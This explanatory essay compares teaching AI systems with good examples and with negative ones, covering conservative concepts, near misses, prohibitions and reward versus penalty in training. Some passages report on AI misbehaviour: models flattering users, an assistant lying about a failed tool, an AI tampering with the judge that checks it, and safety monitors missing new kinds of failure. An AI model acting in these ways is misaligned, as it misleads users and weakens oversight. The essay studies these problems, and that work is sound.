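The comparison probably overstates how well the new filter works. OffensEval consists of tweets, whereas the safe prompts were requests to an AI assistant, so a filter could do well by telling tweets from requests without recognising offensive content. The filter did much worse on XSTest, where harmful prompts are worded much like harmless ones. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, its two versions had to flag 81% and 88% of the safe ones.

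### Deciding what counts as close

These results fit an early and continuing objection to Taylor and Yudkowsky's proposals, that good outputs can form a narrow, irregular region that is hard to describe. Suppose the kettle shop measures similarity by how many characters two emails share. A reply that promises a refund of £95 instead of £35 differs from an acceptable email by one character. A polite and correct answer about a warranty might differ in nearly every word. A sphere wide enough to include the warranty answer will also include the wrong refund. A smaller sphere would exclude some good replies and could still include the wrong refund.

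Choosing the most likely output does not avoid this problem. The atoms in an ordinary warm, full-sized burrito can be arranged in so many ways that any particular arrangement is extremely unlikely. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that the most likely individual burritos would be small, cold and crystalline.

Better features would help, but the learner has to find ones that capture what matters. A safe burrito and a poisoned one can look identical in a photograph, so Yudkowsky wants the learner to draw its boundary around the burritos themselves, not images of them. To do this, the learner has to work out what caused the image, including things the image doesn't show.

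*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparable problem in monitors for AI assistants. The researchers started with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe conversations, then added a detector that used the classifier's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) to measure how far a conversation was from the safe ones. They tested the classifier with and without the detector on seven kinds of misbehaviour that were missing from the training data, at a setting that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The classifier alone caught an average of 38.8% of the misbehaviour, and adding the detector raised this to 44.8%.

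The extra detector helped most with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, where it raised the share caught from 46% to 65%. It barely helped with insecure code, where the share rose from zero to 1.8%. The combined monitor caught only 2.7% of cases in which an assistant lied about a missing or failed software tool. Feng and colleagues suggest that internal activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in training. If so, a new kind of misbehaviour can produce activations similar to those from familiar inputs, and the detector can miss it.

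The region can also be too wide or too narrow. Taylor and colleagues imagine training a system on 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule might allow a tiny one, which would be cheap to make. The narrowest rule would reject every new screwdriver, because the system can't copy any of the originals exactly. Taylor and colleagues want a rule in between, but they are unsure whether "conservative" concepts are a natural category.

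One option is to accept only cases that are unambiguously positive. In the number example, the learner could accept a number only if every remaining rule accepts it. But one of those rules is the memorised list, which rejects every new number, so the learner would never accept anything new. To accept 7, it must first dismiss the list as too contrived, and the examples can't justify this because the list fits all of them.

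### Accidental features and missing cases

A learner that stays close to its examples may also copy features the examples share by accident. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, illustrated this with radioactive burritos. Suppose a distant burst of gamma rays has raised the level of radioactive carbon-14 in the world's food, so every burrito in the training set contains more of it than usual. By the time the machine starts work, the level has returned to normal. Ordinary burritos then fall outside the learned distribution, even though nothing is wrong with them.

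Taylor's measure can then favour a dangerous burrito over a safe one. In Armstrong's story, some of the original burritos contained bits of tin foil, so the learned distribution allows a little metal. The system could fill a burrito with tiny metal machines that filter out ordinary carbon until the proportion of carbon-14 matches the examples. The result would be more natural by this measure than a normal burrito. Armstrong accepted that the story is contrived, but it illustrates how an accidental feature of the examples can make a strange solution score better than an ordinary one.

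Real detectors also react to features that have nothing to do with whether a product is faulty. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced the backgrounds of the MVTec AD product images with random textures, and the scores of popular detectors fell by between 1.7 and 16 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they translated harmless conversations into Swahili. The original classifier flagged none of them, but the version with the added detector flagged 98.4%. After they gave the detector twenty harmless Swahili conversations, the share flagged dropped to 7.6%, and the monitor still caught as much misbehaviour as before.

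This is encouraging for the positive view, because a few good examples corrected most of the mistake. But someone first had to notice that Swahili was missing. A teacher who relies on a narrow region has to think of each harmless variation, much as one who relies on negative examples has to think of each poison. Supporters of the narrow region can reply that wrongly rejecting a good burrito does less damage than serving a poisoned one.

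That reply assumes the learner can safely do nothing, which isn't always true. The clerk's ten emails all offered a refund or a replacement, so the narrowest simple rule may require every reply to offer one. If a customer breaks a kettle with a hammer and asks for a new one, the system can give away a kettle or leave the message unanswered. It could also pass the message to the clerk, as Yudkowsky suggests for unusual steps in a plan, but then the clerk has to handle every kind of request the examples left out.

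A narrow region can also block improvements. Taylor points out that any new way of making burritos will produce some that the old methods were unlikely to produce, most of them harmless. Her system could end up unable to act because it cannot tell which departures from the examples are safe.

### Many outputs and strong optimisation

A series of outputs can be unusual even when each one is ordinary. Suppose the clerk refuses one request in eight and the system, trained on the clerk's replies, refuses every request. Each refusal is only eight times more likely than it was from the clerk, so k is 3. But if the clerk's decisions are independent, the clerk has about a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing ten requests in a row, so k for the series is 30. The limit on the expected harm from each email still holds, but the limit on harm from the pattern, such as a reputation for never giving refunds,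 is about a billion times looser.

Taylor worried that someone who saw enough burritos could work out the distribution f, which might contain a dangerous message. She suggested also measuring how unusual the choice of f is, so that the learner can't pick a strange distribution and then draw many ordinary-looking burritos from it. She considered looking instead for a simple set that contained all the good burritos, but rejected this partly because it assumed too much about how the examples were drawn.

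The way a system chooses among acceptable outputs also matters. If a rule accepts a million possible burritos and one of them is poisonous, a system that picks at random will make the poisonous one once in a million tries. If the poison also makes that burrito the cheapest, a system that looks for the cheapest acceptable burrito will make it every time. Yudkowsky acknowledges that even a simple and narrow concept might contain dangerous cases that a powerful system could find. Taylor's limit on f partly addresses this by stopping the system from putting all its probability on one rare burrito.

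Christiano (2016) doubted that learners need a special method for finding conservative concepts. He had little hope that an AI would extend "burrito" to new cases as its teachers intended. But he argued that if a reliable judge of burritos existed, a learner rewarded by it would have its own incentive to stick to things that were definitely burritos. Yudkowsky questioned whether anyone could build such a judge, since an AI might tamper with it or use a poison that its builders didn't know about.

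Christiano replied that the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the system making the burritos. If it checked 1% of them, it could use fifty times as much computing power on each check as the maker used on each burrito, and the checks would still use only half as much in total as making the burritos. He thought the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win. His approach would also rely on a judge that can recognise a bad burrito, which a narrow region of good examples was meant to make unnecessary.

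## The case for negative examples: named errors and near misses

People can often tell what is wrong with an output without being able to describe a good one. The kettle shop's clerk may struggle to explain why one polite, accurate reply reads better than another, but can easily point out an invented delivery date. Cheng bases a general case for negative teaching on this difference. An older argument, from the early decades of AI research, is that a negative example that is almost acceptable can show exactly which feature of a good output matters.

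### Why faults may be easier to specify than merits

When people choose the better of two replies, they weigh accuracy, tone, length, helpfulness and other qualities together. Cheng points out that the right amount of each depends on the situation and on the others. For example, an explanation that is concise for an expert can be cryptic for a beginner, who needs more detail. A choice between two replies reduces all of this to a single verdict. Cheng concludes that no finite set of rules or comparisons could fully specify what people prefer.

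Errors look more manageable than good replies. According to Cheng, an error is either present or absent, a checker can verify it without determining the best reply, and it remains an error in every context. "Paris is the capital of Germany" is false no matter who asks. A teacher can therefore collect errors one at a time, and can reject a bad reply without knowing how to write a good one. Cheng compares this with chess, where a grandmaster's skill is largely knowing what to avoid.

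Some of Cheng's examples fit this description badly. Cheng's list of prohibitions includes revealing private information, but the clerk may confirm an address to the customer who lives there and must not give it to anyone else. Whether the reply is wrong depends on who is asking, as a preference might. Where errors are easy to check, correct answers usually are too. A program that can reject 76 as the sum of the primes below 20 can also confirm 77. Cheng's argument therefore favours checkable verdicts, whether positive or negative, over matters of taste.

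Cheng also appeals to Karl Popper's observation that one counterexample refutes a universal claim, as a black swan refutes "all swans are white", while no number of confirming cases can prove it. Cheng infers that knowing what is wrong is more secure than knowing what is right. But the counterexample that refutes a learner's hypothesis can be a positive example, such as a good reply that refuses a refund, or the answer "yes" to 2, 4, 7 in Wason's number task.

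Cheng also claims that a rejection carries more information than an approval, because it excludes a whole region of outputs while an approval marks only one point. This conflicts with the earlier example of ten acceptable outputs among a thousand, where one yes carried as much information as about 370 noes. A rejection excludes a region only if the learner can tell which feature of the output caused it. If a written rule explains the rejection, most of the information comes from the rule.

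### Flattery

Cheng uses the same contrast to explain why language models flatter people. Models often agree with a user's false beliefs, and preference tuning can strengthen this tendency. In Cheng's account, a choice between two replies records little of what people value, but it does record a simple feature like agreement with the user. People tend to rate agreeable replies highly, so the model learns to agree. Cheng considers this a structural flaw in preference training that no amount of data can fix.

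Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how the habit grows. In their model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the model before preference tuning, r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the training. Agreement with false beliefs becomes more common if the agreeing replies have a larger average factor than the replies that correct the user. Suppose a customer wrongly believes that the kettle has a ten-year guarantee, and 30% of the system's drafts agree. If those drafts have a reward of 1 and the rest 0, training raises the share that agree to 54% with β = 1 and to 76% with β = 2.

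Shapira and colleagues use the same analysis to derive the smallest correction to the reward that stops agreement from rising above its original level. The correction is a penalty on agreeing replies. In the guarantee example, a penalty of 1 would hold the share at 30%. This remedy counts against Cheng's view that the flaw is built in, although it works by penalising a specific fault, as Cheng recommends.

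Shapira and colleagues trace the problem to raters who favour agreement. Such raters could also cause it through negative feedback. A customer who dislikes being corrected will reject an accurate reply about the guarantee, and a system trained only on rejections would learn to stop correcting people.

### Whether prohibitions converge on acceptable outputs

Comparisons can conflict, since people may prefer reply A to reply B in one context and B to A in another. Cheng argues that prohibitions, by contrast, only accumulate, because each one rules out some outputs and no later one restores them. After enough prohibitions, Cheng claims, any output that remains will be approximately acceptable.

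Prohibitions shrink the set of allowed outputs, but they don't guarantee that the remaining outputs are acceptable. Suppose one output in a million is acceptable, and prohibitions remove 99.9% of all outputs without removing any acceptable ones. Of every million outputs, 1,000 remain, and only one of those is acceptable. In general, if the prohibitions remove no acceptable outputs, the acceptable share of what remains is a/s, where a is the acceptable share of all outputs and s is the share that the prohibitions leave. For 90% of the remaining outputs to be acceptable in this example, the prohibitions would have to leave only about 1.1 outputs in every million.

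A supporter of Cheng could reply that this might not take many prohibitions. If each one halved the outputs left, ten would remove 99.9% of them, and another ten would remove nearly everything unacceptable. But halving the set gets harder, because once the early prohibitions have removed gibberish and insults, the remaining bad replies look more and more like good ones. A polite email that promises £95 instead of £35 breaks no rule about language or manners. The shop could keep adding rules about tone, and each would remove a few more outputs, but none would exclude the wrong refund.

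A prohibition can also remove good outputs. If the shop forbids any mention of an address, the system can't confirm a customer's own address, and more prohibitions won't fix that. The shop would have to write an exception, which would expand the space of allowed outputs that Cheng expects only to shrink.

Cheng would leave helpfulness, creativity and tone to preference learning, partly to keep flattery out of lessons about safety and accuracy. If prohibitions can't teach helpfulness, they will allow many useless outputs. The blank email from the kettle shop breaks no prohibition, and neither does a vague promise to look into the matter. With this concession, the convergence claim can hold only for safety, accuracy and consistency.

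### Whether errors form a finite list

Cheng also holds that all errors could, in principle, be listed. This is most plausible when the learner chooses from a fixed set of answers. A system that sorts birds into ten species can make only 90 different mistakes, one for each pairing of a true species with a wrong one. *The Value of Being Wrong* (2026) found that models classifying images tend to repeat exact confusions, such as calling a song sparrow a fox sparrow. When the models answered open-ended questions about images, their wrong answers rarely repeated exactly, but they were closer in meaning to the right answer than random answers were.

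A teacher can shorten the list by making each item more general. "Never state a falsehood" covers every factual error, but the learner can follow it only if it already knows what is true. "Never say that this kettle holds three litres" is easy to follow but rules out only one mistake. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's example of the poisoned burritos, a ban on "poison" helps only a learner that can recognise poison.

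### What the learner already knows

The case for prohibitions is much stronger when the learner starts with good habits. Suppose 90% of the kettle system's drafts are already acceptable, and a few common faults account for 80% of the bad ones. Prohibiting those faults raises the acceptable share to about 98%. The formula is still a/s, but a is now 0.9 instead of one in a million.

Cheng uses this to explain how models can improve from penalties on their own wrong answers alone. Pretraining has already made good answers fairly likely, so lowering the probability of a bad answer should raise the probability of better ones. However, the probability may go elsewhere. *SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which penalizing an unlikely output mainly raises the probability of the output that was already most likely, whether or not it is correct.

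The effect arises because a language model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the simplest version, a penalty lowers the score of the penalised option and raises every other score in proportion to that option's current probability, so the most likely of them gets the largest increase. Suppose the kettle system has three possible replies to a customer, and the clerk penalises one of them with a training step of size 1.

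| Reply | Before | After a penalty on the rude reply | After a penalty on the wrong refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the wrong refund | 70% | 81% | 58% |
| Correct | 25% | 18% | 36% |
| Rude | 5% | 1% | 6% |

The clerk was right to reject the rude reply, but penalising it makes the correct reply less likely. Penalising the wrong refund, which was the system's most likely reply, makes the correct reply more likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that the squeezing gets worse as the penalised output becomes less likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that handle both images and text, and attributes it to "easy negatives", meaning bad answers the model was already unlikely to give. A teacher who uses penalties should therefore apply them to mistakes the learner is likely to make.

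### Near misses

The idea of teaching with mistakes that are almost right goes back at least to Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). Winston wrote a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of children's building blocks. It converted each scene into a description of the blocks and the relations between them, such as which block supported which. *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky and Papert, 1971) describes how a teacher could teach "arch" in four scenes.

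The first scene was an arch, with two upright blocks and a third lying across them. From this alone, the program could not determine which relations mattered. In the second scene, the uprights touched each other, and the teacher labeled it as not an arch. The program compared the two descriptions, found that contact was the difference, and recorded that the uprights must not touch. In the third scene, which was also not an arch, the uprights did not support the top block, so the program recorded that they must support it. The fourth scene was an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick, so the program widened its description of the top from "brick" to "prism", the smallest category it had that included both shapes.

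Winston called the second and third scenes near misses because they failed to be arches in only one respect. He explained in *Lecture 15*, an MIT class from 2010, that positive examples always made the program's concept broader and near misses always made it narrower. Young, Plotkin and Linz, in *Analysis of an Extended Concept-Learning Task*, express this as two bounds on the concept. The lower bound contains the cases the learner knows are included, and the upper bound marks how broad the concept could still be. Positive examples move only the lower bound, and negative examples move only the upper one.

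One negative example can settle a question that any number of positives would leave open. Suppose the kettle system knows that the shop's rule requires some, all or none of four features: politeness, an order number, fewer than a hundred words, and an offer of a refund or replacement. There are 16 such rules. The clerk's ten good replies have all four features, so they fit all 16 rules, and so would a thousand more like them.

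The clerk now takes one of the good replies, deletes the order number, and rejects the result. This eliminates the eight rules that don't require an order number. No positive example could have shown that the shop requires one, because every acceptable reply includes it.

The value of the clerk's verdict depends on how many of the four features the new reply lacks:

| Features missing from the reply | Rules left if the clerk rejects it | Rules left if the clerk accepts it |
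|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 | 1 |

A rejected reply is most informative when it lacks only one feature. If a rude, rambling email has no order number and no offer, rejecting it leaves 15 of the 16 rules possible, because any of the four faults could be the reason. An accepted reply is more informative the more features it lacks. If the clerk approved the same email, the system would learn that none of the four features was required. To show that a feature is necessary, a teacher should therefore remove only that feature, and to show that features are optional, the teacher should remove as many as the rule allows.

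The calculation assumes that the teacher and the learner describe replies in the same way. Deleting an order number may also leave an awkward sentence, and a learner that notices only the awkwardness will draw the wrong lesson. Winston's program avoided some of this trouble by giving differences such as support and contact priority over others such as colour. Even so, Minsky and Papert warned that examples in the wrong order could put it "irreparably off the track". Young and colleagues show that a learner that keeps both bounds reaches the same concept whatever the order, at least for rules that join their features with "and".

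People can draw the wrong lesson from near misses too, as most of Denny and Benjafield's students did from negative rows that each lacked one required letter.

### Near misses in language models

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested how much a language model gains from wrong answers. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. One question asks which substance is a compound and offers sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water.

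They started with Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and trained two adapters for it. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behaviour while leaving the original weights alone. They trained the positive adapter on questions paired with correct answers ("table salt") and the negative adapter on questions paired with wrong ones ("salt water"). Both learned by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, so the negative adapter became better at producing wrong answers. To answer a test question, the combined system calculated a score for each option a:

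score(a) = log p₊(a | question) − log p₋(a | question)

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities under the positive and negative adapters. It then chose the option with the highest score. An option did well if it was likely as a correct answer and unlikely as a wrong one.

The original model answered 60% of the test questions correctly. Adding the positive adapter raised accuracy to 66%, and adding the negative adapter as well raised it to 81%. The combined system had seen twice as many examples, but this can't explain much of the difference, because doubling the number of positive examples added less than one percentage point on average. Two other models gained about 17 and 18 points when Hamdan and Yuret added the negative adapter to the positive one.

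Most of the improvement came between 64 and 128 negative examples, when accuracy rose by nearly 15 points after only eight additional training updates. The results were similar when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive adapter with the original model, so the system hardly needed the positive training.

Sixty-four wrong answers can't contain the facts needed for more than a thousand test questions. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the relevant knowledge but also gave high probability to plausible wrong answers. Positive training made correct answers more likely without making plausible wrong ones much less likely. The negative adapter raised the probability of wrong answers and lowered that of correct ones, even though it was never trained on a correct answer. Subtracting its score therefore widened the gap between correct and wrong answers.

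To find out which negatives worked best, Hamdan and Yuret trained the negative adapter on three kinds of wrong answer. For the question about compounds, these were:

- a plausible wrong answer from the same question, such as "salt water"
- an irrelevant answer from another science question, such as "reduce the energy requirements"
- unrelated text from a different test, such as "is playing the piano"

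The more plausible the wrong answers were, the more they helped, as Winston's work would suggest. But even unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, four points above positive training alone. Text such as "is playing the piano" contains no information about the mistakes people make in chemistry, so part of the gain must have another source. Subtracting one probability from another may cancel out a general preference for common wording. The negative adapter may also have learned how the test's writers tend to phrase wrong options, which would help on this test without making the model more accurate elsewhere. This second explanation could apply only to the plausible answers.

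The method also can't easily write answers, because it compares options that someone else has supplied. Choosing the right answer can be much easier than writing it. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly in their own words and asked them again as multiple choice. Three models with seven to nine billion parameters reliably picked the right option for 52% to 60% of them. A method that improves how a model chooses between answers could therefore add many points on a multiple-choice test without improving the model's written answers.

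### Plausible but wrong reasoning

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, tested near misses on models that write out their answers. They first used reinforcement learning to train a model to write convincing but wrong solutions to mathematics problems, giving the highest reward to well-formatted solutions with sound-looking reasoning and an incorrect final answer. They then preference-tuned models that had already been trained in mathematics by reinforcement learning, using pairs of solutions. In each pair, the preferred solution was a correct one written by the model being tuned, and the rejected solution was a convincing wrong one.

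For comparison, they ran the same tuning with ordinary wrong solutions, which they had collected by sampling and checking the final answers. The average scores on seven tests, five of them in mathematics, were as follows:

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | With ordinary wrong solutions | With convincing wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
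| Llama3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on convincing wrong solutions beat training on ordinary wrong ones by 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points across the three models. The ordinary ones left all three models worse than they were without the extra training. This supports the view that the choice of negatives matters, but the convincing ones improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 points. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 2.03%, which the individual test scores do not support. The averages printed in the paper are too low because the sum of seven scores was divided by eight.

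Ordinary wrong solutions mostly had faulty logic, while the convincing ones more often applied a wrong theorem or relied on a false fact within an otherwise coherent argument. Di and colleagues think the convincing ones force a model to check a solution's content instead of its general appearance.

Negatives this close to the boundary need accurate labels. In a separate experiment, Di and colleagues removed the reward for reaching a wrong answer, so some of the "rejected" solutions could be correct. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 27.0 on the five mathematics tests, compared with 34.5 under the full method and 33.3 before any of this training.

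Near misses can also make a model worse at easier tasks. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) trained retrieval models, which search a collection for items that match a query. Adding more near misses improved results on hard cases but lowered scores on easy ones and weakened some abilities the models had before training.

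## How often the learner is already right before teaching starts

How much a learner can gain from being told yes or no depends on how often it is already right. Developers therefore need to know roughly how good a model is before they choose between writing out correct answers and marking the model's own answers right or wrong.

### Bits from an answer and bits from a verdict

If a question has exactly one correct answer, and a model gives it with probability p, showing the model that answer supplies −log₂(p) bits. Marking one of its attempts right or wrong supplies, on average,

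H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is the information in a yes and in a no, each weighted by how often it occurs. At a pass rate of one in a thousand, the answer supplies about 10 bits and the verdict 0.011. The model would need about a thousand attempts to find the answer by itself, and the thousand verdicts together would supply only about 11 bits.

A verdict carries the most information, one bit, when the pass rate is 50%. If there is only one correct answer, supplying it gives at least as much information on average as a verdict, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the verdict. Any difference between the two shrinks as the model improves. At a 90% pass rate, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for a verdict, but these figures cover different cases. The first is the surprise when the model's most likely answer turns out to be right, while the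 second is an average that also counts the one time in ten when it is wrong. If the model puts its other 10% on a single alternative, supplying the answer also gives 0.47 bits on average.

Much of a model's progress may happen at low pass rates. A model that picks at random from 100,000 tokens gets a one-token question right about once in 100,000 tries. Getting from there to a perfect score takes five tenfold improvements. If each takes about the same amount of computing, four-fifths of the computing is done while the pass rate is below 10%, where learning whether an answer was right or wrong provides less than half a bit of information on average.

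A right-or-wrong verdict carries less information per token as attempts get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of ordinary text supplies at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. A verdict supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token for a 10,000-token attempt and less than a millionth of a bit per token for a million-token attempt. The article estimates that, overall, training on verdicts yields 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour than training on text.

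These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less. A checker that gave partial credit could supply more than one bit. Bits also differ in value. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment, for example, is of little use.

### What the extra bits are about

When a question has many acceptable answers, the information in a demonstration splits into two parts. The probability that a model would write a particular acceptable answer is p, the probability that it writes any acceptable answer, times q, the share of that particular answer among the acceptable ones. The demonstration therefore supplies

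−log₂(p) − log₂(q)

bits. Say the kettle shop's clerk writes a reply of 100 tokens, each carrying 3 bits, and 5% of the system's own drafts are acceptable. Of the 300 bits in the reply, 4.3 concern what makes a reply acceptable at all. The other 296 or so concern which acceptable reply the clerk happened to write. A verdict on one of the system's drafts supplies only 0.29 bits on average, but all of them concern acceptability.

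Critics' main objection to counting bits is that most of the information in training text concerns incidental wording, while a verdict on an answer concerns the goal itself. They argue that if the number of bits settled the matter, a model should learn more from imitating its own successful answers token by token than from reinforcement learning, but in practice it tends to learn less. They also grant that a few bits about the goal can change a model only slightly. Verdicts could not teach a language from scratch, so the model first needs enough training on text to succeed some of the time.

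Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested a version of the objection by limiting what training could store in a model to 13 adjustable numbers, or 26 bytes. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has seven billion parameters and scored 76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, before this training. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 91%, and fine-tuning on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 adjustable numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and fine-tuning reached 84%. Fine-tuning worked best with at least a million adjustable numbers.

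Their explanation is that a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to store the irrelevant detail along with the useful structure. In reinforcement learning, features that lead to success recur in the rewarded attempts, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

The size of the gain is less certain. In another comparison in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88% on GSM8K instead of 76%, and 92% after training 13 numbers. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected form. The worked solutions also came from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues note that fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might behave differently. The experiment still shows that a model can do well with very little new information when it starts with a high pass rate.

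### Training on only the right or only the wrong answers

Reinforcement learning usually both rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, attempt each of 7,500 training problems from the MATH dataset eight times. One version learned only from rewards for correct attempts, and another only from penalties for incorrect ones.

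They scored the results by Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem with pass rate p, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a Pass@1 of 1% but a Pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliably the model solves problems, while Pass@256 measures whether it can find a solution at all. The table gives both as percentages, for new MATH problems and for the harder AIME 2025 competition. GRPO is a standard algorithm that learns from right and wrong answers.

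| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME Pass@1 | AIME Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Rewards only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Penalties only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with rewards cut to a tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model that never received a reward for a correct answer ended up almost as reliable on MATH as the one trained with GRPO. It also kept its ability to find a solution in 256 attempts, while the model trained on rewards alone lost some of it. The AIME figures are less certain because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

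Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first, and trained it in the mode without that reasoning. Penalties alone raised its MATH Pass@1 to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores in its reasoning mode. Rewards alone did not improve its score. The penalties probably brought out an ability the model already had, since marking an answer wrong doesn't show how to solve the problem.

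### How a reward and a penalty move probability

In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a reward on a token y that has probability π_y raises that token's score in proportion to π_y(1 − π_y) and lowers the score of every other token v in proportion to π_v π_y. A penalty reverses both changes, so the other tokens' scores rise in proportion to the probabilities the model already gave them.

A hypothetical model illustrates the difference. It can begin a solution with method A or B, which both lead to the right answer, or with method C, which leads to a wrong one. The table shows the effect of a training step of size 1.

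| Method | Before | After a reward on A | After a penalty on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 60% | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| B (right) | 10% | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| C (wrong) | 30% | 22.6% | 22.8% |

Either step raises the combined probability of the right methods from 70% to about 77%, but rewarding A lowers B's probability five times as much as penalising C does. If the model keeps being rewarded for A, it may eventually stop using B and become unable to solve the problems that only B can solve. Rewards also continue on problems the model has already mastered, whereas penalties stop once it stops making mistakes.

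However, the difference disappears if the model also receives rewards for B in proportion to how often it uses B. The score changes from rewarding A and B then add up to exactly those from penalising C. This holds in general because the probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, so raising the total for right answers lowers the total for wrong ones by the same amount. Averaged over every answer the model might give, rewards alone and penalties alone push it in the same direction.

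The two models in the experiment must therefore have diverged for practical reasons, such as the limited number of attempts and the reuse of each batch for several updates. In eight attempts, a model has only a 57% chance of trying method B at least once, and only an 8% chance of trying a correct method whose probability is 1% per attempt. Correct methods that the model doesn't try earn no reward, and they become less likely as training favours the ones it does try.

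Penalties have the opposite weakness, since they raise the probability of wrong answers the model hasn't tried. A single penalty on an unlikely token can also have a stronger effect than the formula would predict. The training objective divides each token's probability by its value before the update, which cancels the factor π_y and produces the squeezing effect. Huo and colleagues counteract this effect by alternating reinforcement learning with stages in which the model imitates its own less likely attempts, many of them wrong. For a smaller Qwen model, this raised Pass@128 on one Olympiad-level test by ten points, to 63%.

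### Which verdicts give the clearer signal

Rewards and penalties have the same effect on average, but chance can affect one much more than the other. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that when training rewards successes and ignores failures, the signal-to-noise ratio of a single attempt is at most the square root of the pass rate. At a pass rate of 1%, the ratio is at most 0.1, so it takes on the order of 100 attempts for the signal to match the noise.

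Penalties alone are even noisier at such low pass rates, because nearly every attempt produces a penalty and most of the resulting changes cancel out. If the updates from right and wrong attempts are of similar size, learning from penalties takes about (1 − p)/p times as many attempts as learning from rewards to get an equally clear signal, where p is the pass rate. That is about 16 times as many at a pass rate of 6%, but only about 0.6 times as many at 63%. The same ratio determined how often a positive test exposes a mistake.

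GRPO builds a similar preference into its updates. It subtracts the average score for a problem from each attempt's score, then divides by the standard deviation. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the resulting weights for eight attempts. If only one succeeds, it gets a weight of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If only one fails, it gets −2.65 and each success gets 0.38. If all eight have the same result, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

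Pang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two problems, a hard one it rarely solved and an easy one it rarely failed. Its Pass@8 on AIME 2025 was 22.2%, compared with 16.8% after training on two problems chosen by a standard method. But the untrained model scored 21.5%, so most of the difference came from the standard choice lowering the score.

The results also look sensitive to chance. Pang and colleagues got 16.3% when they trained on the same two problems with ordinary GRPO. Their own method gives wrong answers an adjustable weight, but this weight almost completely cancels when the algorithm divides by the spread of the rewards. The six-point gap between the two methods is therefore hard to attribute to the weighting.

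### What the pass rate predicts

The MATH and AIME results seem to fit the bit count well. The untrained model passes 63% of the time on MATH, so a yes carries 0.66 bits and a no carries 1.44. It passes 6% of the time on AIME, so a yes carries 4.0 bits and a no carries 0.09. Training with penalties alone gave a higher Pass@1 than training with rewards alone on MATH, but a lower one on AIME.

The AIME pass rate can't explain the AIME result, because both versions of the model trained on MATH and received no rewards or penalties on AIME problems. The experiment compares rewards and penalties at one training pass rate, then measures the results on two tests.

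The 63% is also an average over problems. The model could be solving six problems in ten 95% of the time and the other four 15% of the time. A failure on an easy problem would then carry 4.3 bits, but 92% of the failures would be on hard problems, where each failure carries only 0.23 bits. The average failure would carry 0.57 bits instead of 1.44, and the average success 0.33 instead of 0.66.

Even an exact figure for each problem would measure only how surprising the verdict is, not how much the model's weights change or whether the change helps with other problems. A failure caused by a misplaced bracket can be as surprising as one caused by misunderstanding the theorem.

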